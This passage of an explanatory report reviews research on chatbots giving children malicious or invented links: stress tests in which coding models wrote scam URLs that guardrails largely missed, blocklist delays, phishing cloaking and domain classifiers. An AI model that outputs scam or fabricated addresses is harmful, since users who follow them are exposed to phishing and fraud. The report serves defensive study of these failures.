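4. Check the URLs with three detectors: Safe Browsing, ChainPatrol (a service that tracks cryptocurrency scams) and SecLookup (a domain and URL scanner). One flag from any of them makes the URL malicious.

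On average, 4.24% of the programs the models wrote contained a malicious URL. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code. Most programs contained no URL. Of the URLs the models wrote, 12% were malicious.

The models' mistakes usually overlapped. All four wrote addresses on the same 2,029 malicious domains, though three different companies had trained them. Chen and colleagues infer that the companies had collected the same scam pages from the public web. This seems right, and it means switching chatbots would not have helped much.

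The 4.24% rate, about one bad answer in 24, applies only to requests built from scam sites. It measures how models behave when a question leads towards a scam, but not how often ordinary questions lead towards one.

### A harder set for newer models

Chen and colleagues then collected the 3,150 requests that all four models had failed, 1,159 of which did not mention a known scam address. They took all 1,159 and a random 400 of the rest, and three people checked whether each was something a developer might plausibly ask. The researchers tested seven models released in 2025 on the final set of 1,377 requests.

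The table gives the share of requests that produced a program with a malicious URL. The right-hand column covers only the 637 requests that all seven models completed.

| Model | All 1,377 requests | 637 requests all models completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 41.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.4% |
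| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 47.3% | 49.1% |

Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead comes from refusals, since its filter blocked 553 of the requests. It is statistically tied with GPT-5 on the requests that every model completed. Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did far worse than 2.5 Pro even though their training data ends in the same month, so recent data alone doesn't solve the problem.

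These scores come from a stress test whose requests were chosen because earlier models had failed them. Newer models have since superseded all seven tested, and the results may not hold for the models children use now.

Such scores can change quickly. The set contained only requests that GPT-4o had failed, but when Chen and colleagues ran it again in November 2025, GPT-4o failed 50% of them. They suggest that OpenAI had updated the model in between. Some of the drop might have happened without an update, because a model won't always fail again on requests chosen because it failed them once.

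### Guardrails missed almost everything

Many chatbot makers add a guardrail, a second system that screens the model's inputs and outputs. Chen and colleagues fed the malicious programs from the seven models, about 3,450 in total, to three guardrails.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, running a safety model called Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, flagged eight programs. The researchers had added "Use of scam API/website" to its list of forbidden categories, but it assigned all eight to criminal planning. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, flagged 8.4%, or 15% when it saw the request along with the program.

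This isn't very surprising, because guardrails of this type judge what a text means, and a program that calls a scam service reads just like one that calls an honest service. The difference is who owns the domain, which can't be determined from the text. A system that is excellent at spotting violence or sexual content in a child's chat can therefore be useless at spotting a malicious address in the same answer.

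A blocklist, by contrast, would have worked very well here, because each of those programs contained a URL that at least one of the three detectors had flagged. A provider that ran the same detectors on its model's output could have stopped all of them. However, Chen and colleagues accessed the models through a developer interface, and a finished chatbot may have additional checks.

They also gave GPT-4o a web search and told it to verify that the URLs in its code were safe. The share of malicious programs fell from 50% to 29%. In 208 cases the model labeled its own code unsafe and withheld it. In the failures, the search found nothing about the address, pages that didn't clearly call it a scam, or a warning that the model didn't act on. Because the search and the instruction were added together, their separate effects are unknown. Asking the model to investigate an address is a weaker safeguard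 than looking it up in the lists that had already flagged it.

### When a list is the judge

The three detectors would score almost perfectly on those programs because the study used the same detectors to decide which programs were malicious, so the score can't be used as a catch rate. If a model wrote a scam address that none of the detectors flagged, the study recorded it as harmless and left it out of the results.

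The same problem affects the 4.24%. It depends on how many malicious addresses the detectors catch and on how many of their flags are right:

true rate = measured rate × (share of flags that are right) ÷ (share of malicious programs caught)

If every flag is right but the detectors catch only half of the malicious programs, the true rate is about 8.5%. If they catch every malicious program but a fifth of their flags are wrong, the true rate is about 3.4%. Both assumptions are hypothetical, but the study rules out neither. Chen and colleagues argue that using three established detectors from different companies keeps both kinds of error low. That is plausible for false alarms but harder to accept for misses, because all three can be slow to flag the same new site.

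The three detectors are less independent than they sound. The paper gives no totals for each detector, so Safe Browsing's share of the detections is unknown, but its appendix works through one request, about a service that disguises the source of Bitcoin. For nearly every program the models wrote in response, ChainPatrol's verdict rests entirely on MetaMask's list, which also supplied seed sites in the first step. SecLookup also flagged the address in the later round of tests. The Safe Browsing result reads "Unknown threat on Unknown platform", which could mean a match of an unspecified type or no match.

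The study gives some indication of what the lists miss. For the hard requests that named no scam site, the seven models' programs led to 1,853 different malicious domains. The two seed lists, which together held about 300,000 addresses, contained 748 of these domains (40%) and lacked the other 1,105. The real coverage could well be lower, because the requests came from sites on those lists and one of the judges consults one of them. However, many of the newly found addresses were dead when the researchers checked again, and such lists usually accept only live sites. Chen and colleagues reported their finds, and the maintainers of one blocklist added 62 domains.

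Properly measuring how many malicious pages the blocklists miss requires checking pages without using the lists. AV-Comparatives comes closer to this by discarding addresses that turn out not to be genuine phishing pages. Nobody appears to have done the same with a large sample of chatbot links.

### How far coding requests resemble children's questions

The 1,377 hard requests were for code, such as a Bitcoin trading program, and are very different from a twelve-year-old's question about volcanoes. Just over half concern cryptocurrency, while only 26 fall under education and training and 15 under gaming and betting. Each model was instructed to act as an expert programmer and return only code, and the main test had no web search. The URLs were mostly for programs to contact, unlike the links a chatbot gives a child to click.

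For common homework topics the danger is probably much lower, because models usually get the addresses of well-known sites right. The pump.fun case suggests it might be higher when a user wants something no legitimate service offers and scammers have written a page promising exactly that. Children also want things like this, such as free game currency, a way around the school filter, or an early copy of an unreleased game. It is not known whether chatbots answer those requests with scam links. Researchers could test this with Scam2Prompt's method, starting from scam pages aimed at children.

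Teenagers who learn to program copy code from chatbots as adults do, so some will run into the original problem directly. SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say* describes a campaign that the security company Netcraft uncovered, in which fake accounts with invented biographies filled dozens of GitHub projects with references to a fraudulent cryptocurrency service. At least five people had put the malicious code in their own public projects, and some of them appeared to be using AI assistance. Models could also learn the service's address from these projects.

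### A phishing page among the sources

SC Media reports that when Netcraft asked Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, for the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo, the first source it gave was a phishing link. Perplexity had retrieved the link from the web, and the page existed, whereas Netcraft's better-known finding concerns wrong login addresses that GPT-4.1 wrote from memory.

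The Wells Fargo case is a single answer, so it doesn't show how often chatbots give out phishing links. Few children need a bank's login page, though many ask for the login pages of games and school services. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace told SC Media that chatbots should replace the host names they generate with ones taken from real sources. This popular remedy would deal with many invented domains, but it would have let the Wells Fargo link through because the chatbot's source was the phishing page itself.

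A blocklist lookup could have stopped that link if the list already included the page. SC Media doesn't report whether Safe Browsing had listed it.

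## Newly registered domains: the time before a listing, and classifiers that try to fill it

Published figures for how long a new malicious domain takes to reach a blocklist range from under an hour to several months, mostly because researchers measure the time between different events. All the figures in this section come from domain records and automated tests, none of which involved children.

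### Six events in a domain's life

A malicious domain can go through six events:

- Registration: the attacker buys the domain.
- First harmful page: the attacker puts a phishing or malware page on it.
- First victim: someone opens the page and, say, types in a password.
- First report: a person or an automated scanner sends the address to the people who run a blocklist.
- Listing: they add it to the list.
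- Removal: the registrar or registry takes the domain out of the Domain Name System.

Some domains don't go through every event, and many never reach the last two. If the attacker hacks a legitimate site instead of buying a domain, the site's domain may have been registered ten years earlier.

Suppose an attacker registers `free-skins.example` on March 1 and puts up a fake game login page at 9:00 on March 15. A child types in a password at 9:20, someone reports the page at 11:00, and a blocklist adds it at 11:55. The listing comes 14 days after registration, 2 hours 55 minutes after the page went up, and 55 minutes after the report. A paper could call any of these the "detection delay", but only the 2 hours 55 minutes measures how long the page could harm people without a warning. It is also the hardest to measure, because outsiders rarely know when a page went up.

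### What each study timed

*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) traced 690,502 phishing domains using blocklist data from July 2021 to October 2024, mainly from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association. It found registration dates for 76% of the domains. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) covers a newer and larger set of 1.52 million domains. They first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that checks addresses with dozens of security scanners, and at least five scanners had flagged each one.

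*INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) followed 14,474 phishing domains after their listing to see when they disappeared. The project was carried out with ICANN, the body that oversees generic domain names. *PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020) was an experiment with pages whose history the researchers controlled. Over nine months, they put up 2,862 harmless imitations of PayPal phishing pages, reported them, and timed how long Google's, Microsoft's and Opera's lists took to respond.

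| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Registration | First listing | Median 16.3 days for domains attackers bought, 86 days for hacked sites, 42.4 days overall |
| Lim and colleagues | Listing | Last appearance in the registry's records | Mean 11.5 days |
| Mashood and Nabeel | Registration | First appearance on VirusTotal | Median 60 days for domains attackers bought |
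| Nosyk and colleagues | Listing | Removal | Mean 61 minutes |
| Oest and colleagues | Report | Listing | Mean 55 minutes for simple pages, up to 2 hours 58 minutes for pages with common evasion tricks |

The medians of 16 and 60 days include any time the domain sat unused after its purchase. Neither study separates out that time, so the medians don't show that phishing pages stay unlisted for weeks. The 55-minute figure understates the delay because Oest and colleagues reported every page themselves, which leaves out the time a real page stays up before anyone notices it.

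The results also depend on how researchers distinguish domains that attackers bought from honest sites that attackers hacked. Mashood and Nabeel count almost every domain under three years old as bought by an attacker, so their delays can't exceed three years. Lim and colleagues go by the name instead. They count a domain as maliciously registered if it contains a brand name or a near miss, if it belongs to a batch, or if it contains no English word. The last test could misclassify a hacked site whose name is in Polish, for example. Such errors would lengthen the delays, and may help explain why the average for this group is 206 days when the median is 16.

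The delay varies widely with the organization a domain imitates. Domains that imitated the US Postal Service reached a list after a median of 1.4 days, and those that imitated Microsoft after a median of 440. It's unclear how long a fake login page for a children's game would take to be listed.

The two removal times, an hour and eleven days, are compatible because Nosyk and colleagues kept only domains that somebody took down within a month of listing, so their one-hour figure covers only cases in which the registrar or registry acted. They give medians only by registrar, and among the registrars they notified, these ranged from a few minutes to nearly four and a half hours. Notifying the registrar made little difference, as the 768 domains they reported lasted 70 minutes on average.

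Of these four studies, only *PhishTime* timed Safe Browsing. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* reports less encouraging results from a somewhat newer test. In April 2023, Google's blocklist included 10% of test pages that used no evasion techniques within an hour, and 51% after seven days. An average delay doesn't show this problem because it leaves out pages that never reach the list. Oest and colleagues also found that phone browsers blocked fewer of their pages than the desktop versions did, which would matter for children if it still holds.

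### Visits before the listing

Suppose a harmful page stays up for a time L, a blocklist adds it after a delay D, and visitors arrive at an even rate. Then:

share of visits left unprotected = min(D, L) / L

The formula takes the smaller of D and L because a page can't receive visits after it goes offline. For a page that lasts three days, or 4,320 minutes, a delay of 55 minutes leaves 55 / 4,320 = 1.3% of visits unprotected. For a page that lasts 10 minutes, the same delay leaves all visits unprotected.

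| Delay before listing | 10-minute page | 3-day page |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% | 0.1% |
| 55 minutes | 100% | 1.3% |
| 2 hours 58 minutes | 100% | 4.1% |
| 1 day | 100% | 33% |
| 3 days or more | 100% | 100% |

If the average malicious site lasts less than 10 minutes, as Google says, a blocklist has to add a typical page within five minutes of its going live to protect even half its visitors. In a browser that relies on a downloaded list, the delay D also includes the wait for the next download.

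Visits to real phishing pages rarely come at an even rate, because attackers send their emails in bursts and many victims click soon afterwards. The true share of visits that come before a listing is therefore probably higher than the formula gives. Lim and colleagues cite earlier work in which 75% of victims may have reached the page before the blocklist updated. Links in chatbot answers aren't sent out in bursts, so an even rate may fit them better.

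The formula also assumes that every page is eventually listed. If the list only ever adds a share c of such pages, the unprotected share of visits for a delay D shorter than the page's lifetime L becomes 1 − c × (1 − D/L). With c at one half, a three-day page and a delay of 55 minutes, about 51% of visits are unprotected, compared with 1.3% if every page is listed. For long-lived pages, the share that gets listed therefore matters far more than the delay.

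### At least one new domain in ten

About 10% of the generic domains registered in 2025 (8,496,811 of 84,961,989) had appeared on blocklists by May 18, 2026, according to a study that the consulting firm Interisle (2026) sent to ICANN's board that June. Generic domains have endings such as .com and .top, rather than country endings such as .uk. Interisle judges that attackers bought about 98% of the blocklisted domains and that the rest were honest sites hacked later.

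Interisle treats 10% as a minimum and reaches a higher estimate in two steps:

1. Some attackers leave a domain unused for months because security systems trust older domains more. Judging by the previous year, Interisle expects late listings to bring the total to about 10.1 million by the end of 2026.
2. ICANN researchers found that for every three listed domains, another two appeared to come from the same batches of purchases. Adding two-thirds to 10.1 million gives 16.8 million, or 20%.

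The first step looks safe, because 12% of the oldest domains, those created in January 2025, were already on a list. The second is less certain, because when Interisle itself searched for unlisted domains related to listed ones under .loan, .pink and .gift, it found 41%, 38% and 63% more, all below two-thirds. An increase of 40% would give about 14 million domains, or 17%.

The 10% also depends on what counts as malicious. Most of the listings come from Spamhaus and SURBL, which both sponsored the study. They flag domains they consider risky for many reasons, including some domains they find in junk email. Interisle's eight sources listed 14.9 million domains of all ages in 2025, while the four used by the NetBeacon Institute, which also tracks domain abuse, listed 375,311. Interisle argues that many of the extra domains host scams and fraud, which would matter to a child as much as phishing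 does.

Even a wide set of blocklists can miss many domains. The FBI published more than 332,000 domains connected with FUNNULL, a company that supplied infrastructure to online scammers, and only 56.6% ever appeared on the lists Interisle follows. Listing doesn't reliably lead to removal either. Of 76,892 listed .loan domains, about 7% disappeared from the Domain Name System within their first year.

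Low prices help attackers replace the domains they lose. Nearly half of the phishing domains that Nosyk and colleagues studied cost $2 or less. In their statistical model, each extra dollar of discount was associated with 49% more malicious registrations, while a dollar off the ordinary price was associated with only about 7% more. Registrars that let customers' software buy domains or open accounts automatically had about five times as many malicious registrations as those that didn't. These are associations, so ending the discounts might move attackers elsewhere rather than stop them.

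### Classifiers that don't wait for a report

A classifier scores a link from its features, so in principle it can score a domain on the day someone registers it. Classifiers differ mainly in whether they use the text of the URL, the domain's records, or the page itself.

#### The text of the URL

A URL classifier checks features of the address such as its length, the number of dots, words like "login" or "verify", and misspelled brand names. It is fast and doesn't need to contact the site, so a chatbot could run it on every link before showing the answer.

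Many malicious addresses contain few clues that a classifier could use. Mashood and Nabeel found a well-known brand name in only 8.4% of the domains attackers had created. Lim and colleagues found brand names in 36%, but they looked only at phishing and also searched subdomains. An address like `volcano-facts-for-kids.example` would look normal even if an attacker owned it.

In *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis*, Cohen (2025) used a conventional classifier of this type as a baseline, adding a few simple page features such as the number of forms. The baseline caught 87 of 100 malicious pages and wrongly flagged about 17 of 100 harmless ones.

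#### Registration and network data

Other classifiers look up the domain's records. *LOKI* (2025), a system for finding scam websites, uses the domain's age, the time until it expires, the registrar, whether the owner's details are hidden, and whether the owner registered with a free email address. *Real-PGDN* (2025), built to recognise newly registered pornographic and gambling domains, uses features from earlier research, including Domain Name System records and the certificates that sites use for encryption.

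Any one of these features can be weak on its own. Free privacy protection was available for 96.6% of the phishing domains in INFERMAL, but honest customers of the same registrars could get it too. Eight of the ten internet addresses that hosted the most malicious domains in Mashood and Nabeel's data belong to Cloudflare, which also serves many ordinary sites. A domain's ending is more informative. Blocklists flagged 35% of new .top domains in 2025, compared with 5% of new .com domains. But nobody can block all of .com, which had the most flagged domains of any ending, about 1.9 million.

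Whether a domain was bought in a batch is a better clue. Interisle estimates that attackers bought 88% of the listed domains in groups of at least ten, from one registrar, with no more than ten minutes between purchases. In one case, attackers phished users of the messaging app Telegram with 442 .pink domains, each named "teleg" plus four letters. Interisle's blocklists contained 77 of them. A classifier that recognised the pattern could have flagged the others without waiting for reports.

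*PhishLumos* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) automates this kind of investigation with language models. Starting from one suspicious URL, the system looks up past scans, numerical (IP) addresses and certificates, and searches for other sites that share them. It then writes several candidate rules, such as a domain pattern combined with a range of dates, tests each on a small sample, and keeps the best. The median investigation takes a minute and costs $0.23. At that price, checking a million chatbot links would cost $230,000, so the researchers intend the system to investigate only a few starting URLs and produce rules that filters can then apply cheaply. It's designed for campaigns of many similar sites, and a scammer with a single page may leave too few connections for it to find.

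#### The page itself

A page classifier examines what a visitor would see and often the page's code. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* tested Chrome's built-in classifier on known phishing sites over three years ending in April 2023 and found that it detected 14% of them. The classifier consistently failed to block phishing pages without a login form, so at that time it would probably have missed a page that offered free game currency for a phone number. Google may well have improved it since.

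Language models can analyze a page more flexibly. Cohen ran small ones inside the browser, so that no browsing data left the device, and gave them the page's text, a summary of its code and a record of what the page did when opened. The best local model caught 94 of 100 malicious pages and wrongly flagged 10 of 100 harmless ones. It took about 30 seconds per page on a desktop computer and failed to load on a high-end phone. The smallest model ran on the phone but took about 100 seconds per page, and few children will wait that long.

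### Why laboratory accuracy falls

In Cohen's test, half of the pages were malicious, and about nine in ten of the best model's warnings were right. In the earlier example, where 100 of 100,000 links were harmful, the same model would stop 94 harmful links and 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its warnings would be right. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which introduces a large set of phishing pages for testing classifiers, criticises several well-known studies for using half-and-half mixtures like Cohen's.

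It also finds that the training and test pages in many public datasets overlap significantly, so a classifier can score well by recognising near-copies of pages it has already seen. A fairer test uses pages collected later than the training data, because attackers change their methods. They also exploit weaknesses in particular classifiers. The researchers who tested Chrome's classifier found, for example, that a phishing page could escape it by including an excessive number of page elements.

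The more basic problem is that a scanner may never receive the harmful page. With cloaking, a site shows its phishing page to likely victims and something harmless to likely scanners. The site can tell them apart by their network address, apparent browser, or lack of mouse movements. A scanner may get an error message, a puzzle, or a redirect to the real site of the company the attacker is imitating.

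Chiba and colleagues examined 6,020 phishing URLs that human analysts in Japan had confirmed between January 2023 and March 2025. Automated scanners couldn't retrieve the phishing content from 77% of them, and the rate rose from 49% in 2023 to 95% in 2024. Some of the scans may have failed because the pages were already gone. The researchers grouped the URLs into 103 campaigns and compared their system with three classifiers that analyze page content. They measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless sites.

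| Classifier | What it reads | Campaigns caught, page visible (of 18) | Campaigns caught, page hidden (of 85) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishLumos | Registration and network data, past scans | 18 | 85 | 0.1% |
| ChatPhishDetector | Page, with a language model | 18 | 29 | 1.1% |
| Phishpedia | Logos and page appearance | 15 | 1 | 0.2% |
| VisualPhishNet | Page appearance | 12 | 0 | 34.7% |

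The collapse of the page readers is convincing, since software can't recognise a logo it never receives. PhishLumos's perfect score is less convincing. The language model it used dates from April 2025, after the last campaign in the data, so the system searched archives that may have held more evidence than existed when the first victim clicked. For the same reason, its reported median lead of eight days over the human analysts must be a reconstruction of what it could have found. The harmless sites were also mostly corporate or popular, and an obscure homework site that shares a cheap server with scammers would be a harder test.

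Cloaking is a particular problem for a chatbot provider that scans pages from its own data centre. A site can easily tell the provider's scanner from a child at home, so it may show the scanner a harmless page about dinosaurs and the child a fake login. A classifier on the child's device checks the page the child receives, which is a good reason to keep one there despite its errors. Cohen's test used saved copies of pages, so it doesn't show how well a classifier on the device handles cloaking.

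### Blocking every young domain

A blunter approach is to refuse every domain younger than a set age. It needs no report and no look at the page, so cloaking can't defeat it. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of such a rule on chatbot links or children's browsing, but Mashood and Nabeel give the ages at which malicious domains first appeared on VirusTotal:

| Age limit | Attackers' domains that first appeared while younger than this |
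|---|---|
| 1 day | 7.4% |
| 7 days | 29.9% |
| 60 days | 50% |
| 403 days | 90% |

A one-week rule would have blocked about three in ten of these domains when they first appeared, and a rule of more than a year would have blocked nine in ten. Actual visitors could be less protected, because a domain that appeared on day three may still be harmful on day ten, when the one-week rule no longer blocks it. The rule also wouldn't stop phishing pages on hacked sites or old hosting platforms.

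Attackers can also wait before using a domain, since it costs the same whether they use it on the first day or the sixtieth. If many products adopted a 30-day rule, more attackers would wait until it no longer applied to their domains. The delay would still be useful if it gave blocklists time to recognise suspicious batches of domains.

Blocking new domains also blocks legitimate sites. At the 2025 registration rate, about seven million generic domains are less than 30 days old at any time, and by Interisle's estimates 80–90% of them don't belong to attackers. Many are probably empty, but others are for new schools, renamed clubs, newly announced games, or flood relief funds.

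Children may not come across such sites often. Suppose one harmless link in 1,000 leads to a domain under 30 days old. In the example of 100,000 links, a 30-day rule would block about 100 harmless links. If 15 of the 100 harmful links were on domains that young, as in the earlier hypothetical mix, the rule would block all 15, while the blocklist alone would block four or five. The rule would therefore catch about ten more harmful links and raise 100 false alarms, which is a poor ratio but far better than that of Cohen's page reader.

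Avoiding new domains is also a more reasonable tradeoff for a child than for an adult. An adult may need a particular new site, such as a supplier's or an employer's. A twelve-year-old who asks for three good websites on volcanoes can use older ones, and the chatbot can substitute them for new ones without showing a warning. If a child does need a specific new site, a parent or teacher could approve it. Exceptions need care, since a child in trouble may need a new helpline.

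A rule against newly registered domains would exclude almost no useful links that a chatbot writes from memory, because the model can't have learned about a site that opened after its training data ended. If somebody registered the domain after that date, either an earlier owner let it lapse or the model invented the name and someone later bought it. In both cases, the link needs further checks before it is given to a child.

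The main difficulty is finding out how old a domain is. Mashood and Nabeel had no usable creation date for about one domain in ten. Lim and colleagues could get dates from the official lookup services for only 62% of theirs, and used other records for the rest. Registration data is especially incomplete for domains with country endings, which many schools and museums outside the United States use. A filter that treats every domain of unknown age as too new would block some sites that have been online for twenty years. Letting those domains through would give attackers a reason to choose country endings. A chatbot provider could reduce the problem by accepting other evidence of age, such as the date when a search engine or web archive first recorded the site.

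## Domains that the model invents

Safe Browsing does not flag an invented domain such as `volcano-facts-for-kids.example`, which becomes dangerous if someone registers it. Nearly all the figures in this section come from automated tests. One set comes from real clicks by people of unknown age, and none is specific to children.

### Why a model writes addresses that don't exist

A model that writes a web address from memory follows the usual pattern: the organisation's name, sometimes a word like "kids", "login" or "app", and then an ending such as ".com".

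Suppose a pupil asks for the homework portal of the made-up Brightwater School. The model has to settle whether to shorten the name, whether to include the word "school", and which ending to use. If it gets each of these right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole address is right 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. For a famous site, where each choice might be right 99% of the time, the result is 97%. (All these percentages are hypothetical.)

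Models usually give the correct domains for well-known brands. In *ClaimMirage*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) asked five open models without web search for the official domains of 64 such brands, mostly in technology. Each model got between 54 and 61 right. The smallest, Gemma 4B, got 54 right and declined to answer for the other ten, which is much better for a child than a confident guess.

Models are less accurate about less documented brands. In *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) asked four models to list exactly 50 domains belonging to each of 36 brands. When the models answered from memory, between 54% and 82% of the domains they listed belonged to the brand, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed only correct domains for some brands but invented domains for others, including Roblox and TikTok. Across the models, only 34% of the domains listed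 for Roblox and 46% of those listed for TikTok were correct. Both are among the tested brands that children are most likely to ask about.

The test exaggerates the problem because a model told to list exactly 50 domains for a brand has to invent some if the brand owns fewer. A chatbot asked for one login page should invent domains less often.

Web search doesn't always help. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 74% from memory but 5% with a search tool, because the tool timed out for most brands and the model then made up plausible domain names. A child who sees that a chatbot "searched the web" can't tell whether the search returned anything.

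### Path, subdomain or registrable domain

A model can invent any part of an address, and the part determines who can later put a page there. Suppose a real museum owns `kidsmuseum.example`:

| What the model invents | Example | What happens at first | Who can create the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | `kidsmuseum.example/volcano-worksheet` | The museum's site returns "page not found" | The museum |
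| Subdomain | `learn.kidsmuseum.example` | Usually a browser error, because the host name doesn't exist | The museum |
| Registrable domain | `kidsmuseum-learn.example` | A browser error | Anyone who buys the name |

The last two examples differ by a hyphen and word order, and a child would have no reason to trust one more than the other. Researchers Mashood and Nabeel also mix up the two kinds of name. They describe Claude's typical mistake as inventing subdomains, but their example, `fastly-cdn.net`, is a registrable domain.

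Strangers can buy only registrable domains, but some shared platforms let them claim other parts of an address for free. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes how models invent the names of accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An attacker can open an account under the invented name and take over every address that contains it. Similarly, anyone could claim an invented address such as `volcano-club.sitebuilder.example` on a free website builder.

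### Four states of an invented domain

If a model invents a domain, whether a blocklist blocks the link and what the child sees depend on who owns the domain when the child clicks.

| State | What a blocklist returns | What the child meets |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | SAFE | A browser error |
| Parked (registered, but with no real site) | Usually SAFE | Adverts, a "for sale" notice or a blank page |
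| Owned by a harmless third party | SAFE | A working site, but the wrong one |
| Owned by an attacker | SAFE until somebody lists it, then UNSAFE | A fake login page, a malicious download or a scam |

Only the last state ever calls for a warning from a blocklist.

The owner of a parked domain may plan to sell it or to use it later. According to an article on CircleID, a news site for the internet industry, 32% of look-alike domains owned by third parties are inactive but set up for email, and their owners can switch them to active use at any time. A chatbot that checks a link to one of these domains before the switch would find an empty page.

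A domain that the model invents may belong to a legitimate site that is still unsuitable for a child, such as a wine shop or an adult forum.

### Netcraft's login test

Netcraft ran an early test, which Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) covered in July 2025. In Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, researchers asked models of the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. They used ordinary wording, for example that the user had lost a bookmark. Over several rounds, the models gave 131 host names under 97 domains:

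- 64 domains (66%) belonged to the right brand.
- 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or had no active content.
- 5 (5%) belonged to unrelated, legitimate businesses.

About a third of the domains were therefore not the brand's. Netcraft concluded that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own, but this doesn't follow, because the test counts each domain once, however often the models gave it. Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times, giving the right domain 95 times and a different wrong one each of the other five times. Five of its six domains are wrong, but only 5% of its answers are. Netcraft doesn't say how often each domain came up.

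The 28 inactive domains also mix two states. A stranger could buy the unregistered ones, but the parked ones already had owners.

Netcraft found that credit unions, regional banks and mid-sized platforms fared worse than global companies, and suggested this was because the smaller organisations appear less often in training text. If that is right, a village school or a local football club should fare worse still, though nobody appears to have tested this.

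### False links from chatbots with web search

More recently, in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) opened the links cited by ten chatbots that search the web. They counted a link as invented if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had never stored a copy. By this measure, between 3% and 13% of the links were invented.

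Deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary search chatbots. Most of that difference came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3%, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend patterns from several retrieved pages into an address that belongs to none of them, and that OpenAI's may stick more closely to pages it has visited. They couldn't confirm either explanation from outside the systems.

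They also gave expert-written questions to three somewhat newer models and counted all dead links, including real pages that had since disappeared. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate varied by subject, and on health questions 17.4% of Claude's links were dead. The companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

These tests don't distinguish missing pages on real sites from domains that don't exist. Most of the failures are probably missing pages, which a stranger can't take over.

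Figures from real use are lower. In *New Study* (2025), the marketing software company Ahrefs analyzed 16 million addresses that chatbots had sent visitors to. About 1% of the addresses people reached from ChatGPT led to a "not found" page, compared with 0.2% from Gemini and, according to Search Engine Journal, 0.15% from Google Search. Of all the links ChatGPT gave, clicked or not, 2.4% were broken.

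The click figures come from software that counts visits on the sites people reach. An unregistered domain has no site where visits can be counted, so the figures leave out the invented domains that an attacker could buy.

### Unit 42's study

The largest test of invented domains is Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published on June 30, 2026. Unit 42 is the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It calls an invented domain that an attacker has registered or could register a "phantom domain". The study had three stages:

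1. An AI agent researched 913 brands and wrote prompts about their products, portals and developer tools. It discarded prompts that were too similar, which left 685,339.
2. Two small models answered the prompts. One came out in April 2025 and the other in June 2025. Unit 42 doesn't name them and calls them LLM1 and LLM2. Each ran at three temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are.
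3. Software checked each of the 2.1 million different URLs in the answers against threat records, opened live pages, and looked up who owned the domains.

The main results were:

| Result | URLs | Share of all URLs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as malicious | 13,229 | 0.61% |
| High-risk (parked, adult or with too little content to judge) | 41,313 | 1.90% |
| Not resolving | 809,455 | 37.28% |

Unit 42 reduced the URLs that didn't resolve to about 250,000 unregistered domains.

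The 37% is weak evidence about everyday questions, because the researchers designed the prompts to provoke invention by using known weaknesses of language models, such as a tendency to accept a false premise. One prompt asked for the administrative dashboard for a postal marketplace's campaigns. An honest answer might be that no such public page exists, but Unit 42 discarded answers without a URL, so the study doesn't show how often the models gave that answer. The sectors the study lists, from finance to gambling, don't include games or education.

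The count of 13,229 flagged URLs leaves out any malicious pages that the threat records missed, as does the count in Chen and colleagues' test of scam addresses. About two-thirds of the flagged URLs were for malware and 16% for phishing. Some of the URLs may be on scam sites the models learned about in training, and others on invented domains that attackers had already bought. Unit 42 doesn't separate the two, so the count doesn't show how many invented domains attackers own.

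Temperature made less difference than one might expect. At the most random setting (1.5), 43.1% of the URLs didn't resolve, compared with 32.5% at the middle setting (0.7) and 34.6% at the most predictable (0.1). The malicious share stayed at about 0.6% at all three settings. A provider therefore can't fix the problem by making its model more predictable. This may even help an attacker, because a model that repeats the same mistake sends more people to the same domain.

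For LLM1, 44.6% of the URLs didn't resolve, compared with 27.5% for LLM2. But Unit 42 classed 20% of LLM2's failures as inventions of a whole domain, a much higher share than LLM1's. The published percentages imply roughly 50,000 such URLs for LLM2 and 35,000 for LLM1. If the classification is right, LLM2 gave attackers more domains to buy, even though fewer of its links were broken.

Palo Alto Networks sells products that it says protect customers from phantom squatting, and the report lists them. The company therefore benefits from large counts, though this doesn't make the counts wrong.

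### How 87,630 URLs could yield 250,000 domains

Two of Unit 42's figures don't seem to fit together. The report sorts the 809,455 failures into three types:

- 49.7% are invented paths on registered domains.
- 39.5% are invented subdomains of existing domains.
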